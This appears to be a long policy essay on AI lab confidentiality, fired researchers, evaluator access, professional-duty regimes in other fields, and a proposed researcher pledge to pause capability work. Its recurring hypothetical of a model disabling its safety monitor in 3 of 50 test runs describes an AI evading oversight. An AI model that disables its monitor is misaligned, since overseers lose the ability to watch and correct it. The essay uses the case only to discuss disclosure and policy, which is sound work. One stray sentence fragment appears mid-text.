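The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, since many people use them for privacy, but they also destroy the record that could clear someone. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing more secrets or its employees' private messages. The researchers have made specific claims that OpenAI could answer, but it has mostly replied in general terms. Wang's case seems to have little to do with evaluators, so there may not be one explanation for all three.

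In 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had sent the board a memo criticising the company's security. OpenAI accused him of leaking. According to thezvi's summary in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner says that the document he was accused of leaking contained nothing secret, and that the company told him he wouldn't have been fired if he hadn't sent the memo.

On October 29, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted answers by November 13.

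### Why the dismissals matter to evaluators

An evaluator needs employees to tell it where to look. Suppose a company has 400 files of test results and lets METR choose 20. If METR chooses at random, it has a 5% chance of getting the one file that shows the model disabling its monitor. If an employee tells METR that the March tests are worth reading, the chance is close to 100%. She can do this without sending the file or breaking into anything, as long as she feels free to speak.

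This is why the reason OpenAI allegedly gave Korbak matters. If employees believe that an informal remark to an evaluator could end their careers, they will probably send every message through lawyers and answer only what the evaluator asks. The evaluator would then have to base its report more on what management chose to show it. Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI might also use the firings to justify giving outside auditors less access. They asked the company to keep Sam Altman's public promise of September 12 to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to employees'. Three days before that promise, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) had written to Altman about reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of its agents' failures.

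SB 53 probably wouldn't protect an employee in this position, even if everything Korbak says is true. It protects reports of catastrophic risk made to the Attorney General, a federal authority, the employee's manager or a colleague with power to investigate, and METR is none of these. A researcher who described such a risk to METR without permission would be breaking confidentiality. LawAI notes that evaluators aren't protected from retaliation either, so a company could drop one whose findings it disliked.

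Companies can reduce the problem by writing down what staff may tell an evaluator. The researchers asked OpenAI to do this. Clear rules would also help a company that has had a real leak.

### Why companies want confidentiality

The strongest reason for restricting disclosure is security. The designs and weights of leading models are attractive to spies, and the Free Press Journal notes that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. A company can't protect much if each employee decides alone what to send to an outside expert. But this argument applies mainly to informal channels. It is a poor reason to discourage a report to the Attorney General, and evaluators can adopt their own security rules. METR, for example, published a description in February 2026 of how it protects confidential information.

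Companies also worry about misuse. If the researcher published the instructions that led the model to disable its monitor, other people could try them on the released version. She could leave them out and still tell the public how serious the failure was, how often it happened and whether the company fixed it. Only a regulator who wanted to reproduce the test would need the instructions.

Former employees can also be wrong or out of date. The researcher saw 3 failures in 50 runs, but she may not know that a colleague later traced them to a broken test, or that the company retrained the model after she left. The company may be unable to correct her in public without revealing more about its systems. Managers might also fear that staff will stop recording alarming results if a former colleague could publish them out of context.

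A former employee may not know what the company found after she left. A confidential investigation mostly solves this problem, because an official can ask the company for the later results before anyone raises a public alarm. For the same reason, whistleblower laws generally require her to have a reasonable belief, meaning good grounds for her report, rather than to know everything the company knows.

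If strict confidentiality lets former employees speak only in general terms, the public can't easily tell someone who has seen a dangerous test result from someone who is guessing. Platformer criticised the "Right to Warn" signers for accusing their companies of recklessness while offering few details. The criticism was fair from a reader's point of view, but the signers' main grievance was that confidentiality agreements stopped them from giving those details.

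## How do other fields bind the person as well as the employer?

Lawyers, licensed engineers and senior bankers keep some professional duties when they change jobs, because a court, board or regulator can punish them personally. People who have handled American government secrets owe some duties for life. Nothing similar exists for AI researchers. A legislature could create similar duties, but it would first have to decide what safe practice requires of an individual researcher. It would also have to avoid copying the rules on government secrets, which make it very hard for former employees to warn the public.

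### Lawyers

American lawyers can never reveal a former client's information without permission unless an exception applies, but they may use it in ways that don't disadvantage the client, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers’ Duty of Confidentiality, Part V*.

Under the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 1.9 Duties to Former Clients*, a lawyer also needs a former client's written consent before she represents an opponent in the same matter or a closely related one. For example, if she obtained the environmental permits for a shopping centre, she can't help the neighbours fight its rezoning on environmental grounds without that consent, but she can defend one of its tenants against eviction. General knowledge of how a client's organisation works won't ordinarily disqualify her, but knowing specific facts that matter to the new case usually will, unless they are out of date.

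Law firms can't use most non-competes. The New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Rule 5.6. Restrictions on Right To Practice* forbids them, except in terms on retirement benefits or the sale of a practice, because they limit both the lawyer's independence and the client's choice of lawyer. Law firms protect secrets without non-competes, which weakens the argument that AI companies need them. The comparison is imperfect because a client's secrets matter in a handful of related cases, while a good training method is useful at every AI company.

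States differ on whether a lawyer must warn of a danger she learns about from a client. If a client has accidentally spilled toxic waste into a town's water supply, and people may die unless somebody acts, the North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information* requires her to tell the authorities. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information* only permits it. In both states she may reveal no more than she needs to prevent the death or serious injury, which must be "reasonably certain". Many AI warnings would fail that test. For example, a model that disables its monitor in 3 of 50 runs may never hurt anyone.

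The American Bar Association (ABA) notes in its model rules that state courts have ultimate authority over lawyers. Breaking professional conduct rules can lead to discipline, and a lawyer who loses her license can't get it back by joining another firm.

### Licensed engineers

American states license engineers through public boards. The *Model Law* (2023), a template from the boards' national council, NCEES, requires an engineering degree, two exams and usually four years' experience. The board publishes a list of everyone it has licensed. Anyone can file a complaint, and the board can demand records. It can then fine the engineer or suspend or revoke her license for negligence, misconduct or false statements.

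Changing employers or states does little to protect an engineer from discipline. A board can discipline her for conduct that another state or country has already punished, if the board's own rules forbid something similar. She also remains responsible for her engineering work even if she did it as a firm's employee.

Engineers have a stronger duty to warn than lawyers do. If managers overrule an engineer in a way that endangers life or property, the National Society of Professional Engineers' *Code of Ethics for Engineers* requires her to notify her employer or client and any other appropriate authority. In one case, the society's ethics board found it unethical for an engineer to have kept quiet about safety violations because of a confidentiality agreement.

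 despite the agreement.

A professional society can enforce its code only against its own members, but some states have made the duty to notify part of their licensing rules. One such rule, published by Justia, requires engineers to notify their employer or client "and/or" another authority. That wording may let an engineer comply by telling only the manager who overruled her.

These duties mostly don't apply at technology companies. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 6747* exempts people, including contractors, from licensing when they do engineering work on the products of an industrial or research and development corporation, except in civil engineering. Even if California treated training a model as engineering, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic would probably not need a license.

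### British finance

Britain holds named managers responsible for particular parts of a bank. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a regulator approves each senior manager, and a written statement sets out her responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in her area and she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it, the regulator can fine her or ban her from the industry. Banks must also check each year that less senior staff whose jobs could allow them to do serious harm are fit for their roles.

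Conduct records follow these people to their next financial job through regulatory references, which the new employer must request. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires the old employer to provide one even if the person resigned. The FCA's *SYSC 22 Regulatory references* can also cover someone who worked in an overseas office. A bank that discovers in 2029 that a trader who left in 2026 had falsified records must update her reference if she still works for the firm that received it. The duty to update lasts six years after she leaves the bank. The FCA's *SYSC 22.2 Getting, giving and updating references* limits how far back the bank must look, except for serious misconduct.

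If AI had a regime for sharing employee records like the one in banking, a startup could learn that its new hire had faked a safety test. The regime would have to cover startups, though, because a banker's record isn't passed on to employers outside the banking regime.

References could also discourage employees from raising concerns. Large British banks must put a director in charge of protecting whistleblowers, but the old employer still writes the reference and could use it to punish a critic. A reference system for AI companies would need somebody independent to hear disputes.

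Ministers want to halve the regime's burden because it is so expensive, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026). Forvis Mazars' *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) reports that the planned changes would remove the annual checks from primary legislation and let regulators design a lighter replacement.

### Government secrets and Frank Snepp

Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968 and promised not to publish anything about the agency, during or after his employment, without its approval. He later published a book about the CIA's activities in South Vietnam without submitting the manuscript. The government sued, but for the purposes of the case it didn't claim the book contained classified information.

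Snepp still lost in the U.S. Supreme Court. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the majority held that he had violated a position of trust by skipping the review, whatever the book contained. It imposed a constructive trust, which gave the government the book's profits. He had already received about $60,000 in advances. He also had to submit his future writing about the agency for review.

In prepublication review, a former employee sends a draft to the agency, which checks it for classified material and asks for cuts. If they can't agree, the majority in Snepp v. United States expected the agency to go to court to stop publication. The agency reviews everything because an author may not realise that a harmless-looking detail could expose a source. The CIA's director testified that Snepp's book and others like it had made foreign intelligence services and sources nervous about cooperating.

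Three justices dissented. Justice John Paul Stevens compared the promise to a non-compete and thought courts should ask whether it was reasonable, especially since it had no time limit. He also warned that an agency could use its review to delay a critical book or persuade the author to soften it. The majority replied that law designed to protect competition "simply has no bearing" on a contract that the CIA's director made under a statutory duty to protect intelligence sources.

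That reasoning does little to help AI companies because they have no such statutory duty. A lifelong review clause in a private employment contract would still have to be enforceable under ordinary contract law.

### Nuclear and export controls

Some laws restrict information no matter who holds it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons even if the person who worked it out never had a government job. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, although its author said he had relied on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the ban was constitutional.

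American export controls cover some unpublished technology with military uses. If an engineer in California explains it to a foreign colleague in the next office, the law can treat the conversation as an export to the colleague's home country. A person who deliberately violates these controls can face up to 20 years in prison.

Export rules can also restrict a person's work. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred Americans, whoever employed them, from helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips unless they had a license. This is probably the closest existing precedent for a law that bars people from training very large models at a company without safeguards. However, the chip rule depends on the factory's country, while an AI safety rule would have to depend on how carefully the employer works.

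Export controls generally don't apply to unclassified technology that anyone can freely read, so posting a method online may be legal even when showing it privately to one foreign colleague is not. This exception could help a researcher who wants to warn the public, but it would make export controls a very poor way to control a method for evading monitors. Nuclear secrecy rules have no similar exception, so publishing a secret design could be a crime even if the purpose is to prove that the design is dangerous.

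| Field | Main duty | Who enforces it? | How long does it last? | How does it treat warnings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | Keep clients' secrets and don't switch sides | State courts and disciplinary bodies | For life | Some states require them to prevent death or serious injury; others only permit them |
| Licensed engineers | Put public safety first | State boards | As long as the engineer is licensed | Engineers must report some dangers when overruled |
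| Senior British bankers | Take reasonable steps to prevent breaches | Financial regulators | While in the role, with reference updates for six years after leaving | The law protects reports to regulators, but a bad reference is a risk |
| People with US classified information | Protect secrets and, for many, submit writing for review | Agencies, prosecutors and courts | For life | Official channels only |
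| People with controlled nuclear or export knowledge | Don't share it or do certain work without permission | Federal agencies and prosecutors | As long as the controls apply | Depends on the secret; publication may itself be a crime |

In each field, a public body can enforce a defined duty, and the penalty still applies after the person changes jobs. Lawyers, engineers and senior bankers are also listed on a public register, which makes enforcement easier because a new employer can check it before hiring.

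### What would an AI researcher's duty say?

A law could forbid researchers from falsifying safety tests, or from using more than 10^26 operations to train a model for a company without a published safety framework. It could also require them to tell a public body when managers overrule them about a serious danger. California's ban on non-competes would void a contract with these terms, but not a statute.

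A board could enforce the rule against falsifying tests now, because everyone understands what it means to fake a result. A general duty to build models safely would be harder to enforce. An engineer who approves a weak bridge has broken standards that other engineers can look up, but if a researcher approves a model that disabled its monitor in 3 of 50 runs, there is no agreed standard for whether 3 is too many. Companies' frameworks differ on such questions and change often, so a board that punished her for negligence would mostly be enforcing its own opinion.

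Regulators would also have to decide whom to cover. Licensing everyone in the jobs that Zeki Data tracked would mean licensing at least 20,900 people at ten companies. If regulators instead named ten managers at each company, as in British finance, they would supervise only 100 people. Those managers decide whether to release a model, and the personal penalty would still apply to them if they moved to a startup. But this approach would not cover gifted researchers who have never managed anyone, who may be the people a careless startup most wants to hire.

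A full licensing system could also keep good people out. If it copied the engineers' four-year experience requirement, someone who started work on the day ChatGPT came out would not qualify until November 2026. A board run by staff from large AI companies might use its rules to keep startups from hiring. Antitrust law provides some protection. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that a licensing board controlled by active members of the profession is immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it.

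A voluntary professional society would be easier to start but weaker, because a member expelled for faking a test could carry on working. It would also have to avoid restricting competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) lost a case over competitive bidding, though it notes that the ruling left state boards' rules in force and the society free to lobby for new laws.

AI systems now write much of the code, which raises the question of what a researcher is personally responsible for. Under the NCEES template, an engineer may seal work that others prepared only if she was in responsible charge of it. A law could likewise make one named person responsible for each large training run, even if AI agents did most of the work.

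### Researchers abroad

A California license couldn't stop a researcher from training a model in London or Beijing. Countries could recognise one another's disciplinary decisions, as American engineering boards can. But they would first need similar rules, and Britain doesn't even have a framework law for its AI companies.

The United States could restrict what Americans do abroad, as its chip rule does. That wouldn't cover foreign researchers who trained in California and then went home, and it might encourage some of them to leave before the duty applied. A licensing system would probably work best where researchers most want to live and where companies have the most computing power, since researchers would give up a lot by leaving either.

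### Why the secrecy model is dangerous

A government worried about spies may find the CIA's rules attractive for AI. The rules bind people for life, wherever they work, and give the government a remedy even without proof that anyone revealed a secret.

Suppose a law required the researcher in San Francisco to submit anything she wrote about her former company's models to a review office. She drafts an article about the 3 failures in 50 runs. The office might sensibly remove the prompts that caused them. It might also ask the company for advice, and the company would have a strong reason to call the failure rate sensitive. The public would keep using the model during the review. If she published without waiting for approval, she could lose her earnings from the article even if it contained no secrets.

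Like a non-disparagement clause, the law would do nothing about how safely she worked at the startup.

Some secrecy is still reasonable, because researchers shouldn't be free to publish model weights or detailed instructions for a biological weapon. A review system could cover only those categories, give reviewers two weeks to object, and let researchers publish if the reviewers miss the deadline. Reports to a regulator should need no review.

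### Promises researchers make themselves

Researchers could also bind themselves. Biologists did something similar with mirror life, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary living things. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. They argued that nobody should create such bacteria without strong evidence of safety. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

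The halt shows that scientists will sometimes give up work they pioneered. But mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade from being created, few laboratories were working on them, and no company's share price depended on them. An AI researcher who stops may lose a very large income while her competitors carry on.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a forum post from May 2026, proposed a conditional pledge inspired by the mirror-life halt. A researcher would promise to stop making AI models more capable for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at each of the leading companies signed the same promise. She could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The post leaves both numbers open and suggests first surveying researchers on what they would accept.

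The seven proposed companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Every company must reach *N* signatures, so the staff at the least willing company can block the whole pledge. Suppose *N* is 100, and 1,450 people sign at the five American-owned companies, with more than 100 at each. If only 30 sign at Alibaba and 20 at DeepSeek, nobody has to stop. The post asks whether Western researchers would accept a version without the Chinese companies.

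Even if the pledge took effect, the direct delay might be small. If those 1,450 people were all among the 20,900 whom Zeki tracked, they would be about 7% of that group. If everyone contributed equally, the ten companies would lose roughly six days of their total research work in a three-month stoppage. The loss could be much larger if the signers included the people who run the biggest training jobs. The public signal would probably matter more than the lost work, and the post expresses hope that it would push governments to act.

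### Who has really signed?

The organisers would need to confirm where signers work, because a few dozen false accounts could otherwise trigger the pledge. They would also need to do this without the employers finding out. The obvious check is a message to a work email address, but the employer may be able to see it. The post says it has no risk-free solution. It proposes keeping signers' names secret until the pledge takes effect and publishing only the number of signers at each company, without naming the companies.

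Fear of exposure is realistic. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter that researchers signed in July required much less of them, yet 267 of the first 1,134 signers stayed anonymous, according to a copy of the list (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

Someone who walks out could lose her job, and some signers couldn't afford months without pay. Foreign researchers could lose their visas too. Chinese researchers might face government scrutiny as well as dismissal. US federal labour law protects many walkouts over pay or working conditions, but might not protect one meant to slow down an entire industry.

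A commenter on the post raised a different problem, that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The post's author agreed that it may soon be too late for a walkout to have a large effect.

### Could a court enforce the pledge?

A pledge among AI employees not to work on making models more capable probably couldn't be enforced in California. Contract law can make an exchange of promises binding, but the signers wouldn't know one another's names when signing, and they might disagree about which work the pledge covers. A signer who kept her promise would also struggle to prove how much money she lost when someone else broke theirs. The state's ban on non-competes is a bigger obstacle, since it isn't limited to contracts with employers.

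An English court might be more willing to enforce a short, clearly worded pause, but it would first ask whether the signers meant to create a legal obligation. Snepp's case doesn't help, because he made his promise to an agency with legal authority to demand it.

Enforcement would depend mostly on reputation. Once the organisers published the names, colleagues could see who had signed and who was still training models. That might be enough for people who care what other researchers think of them, but probably not for someone with a large offer from a startup.

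The proposal also has a gap when people change jobs, because signers should withdraw their pledge if they leave the company where they made it. A researcher could sign at Anthropic, join a startup that isn't on the list and have no obligation when the pause began. The organisers could fix this by asking each person to promise not to do the work anywhere, and by letting signers change the employer listed on their pledge without withdrawing it.
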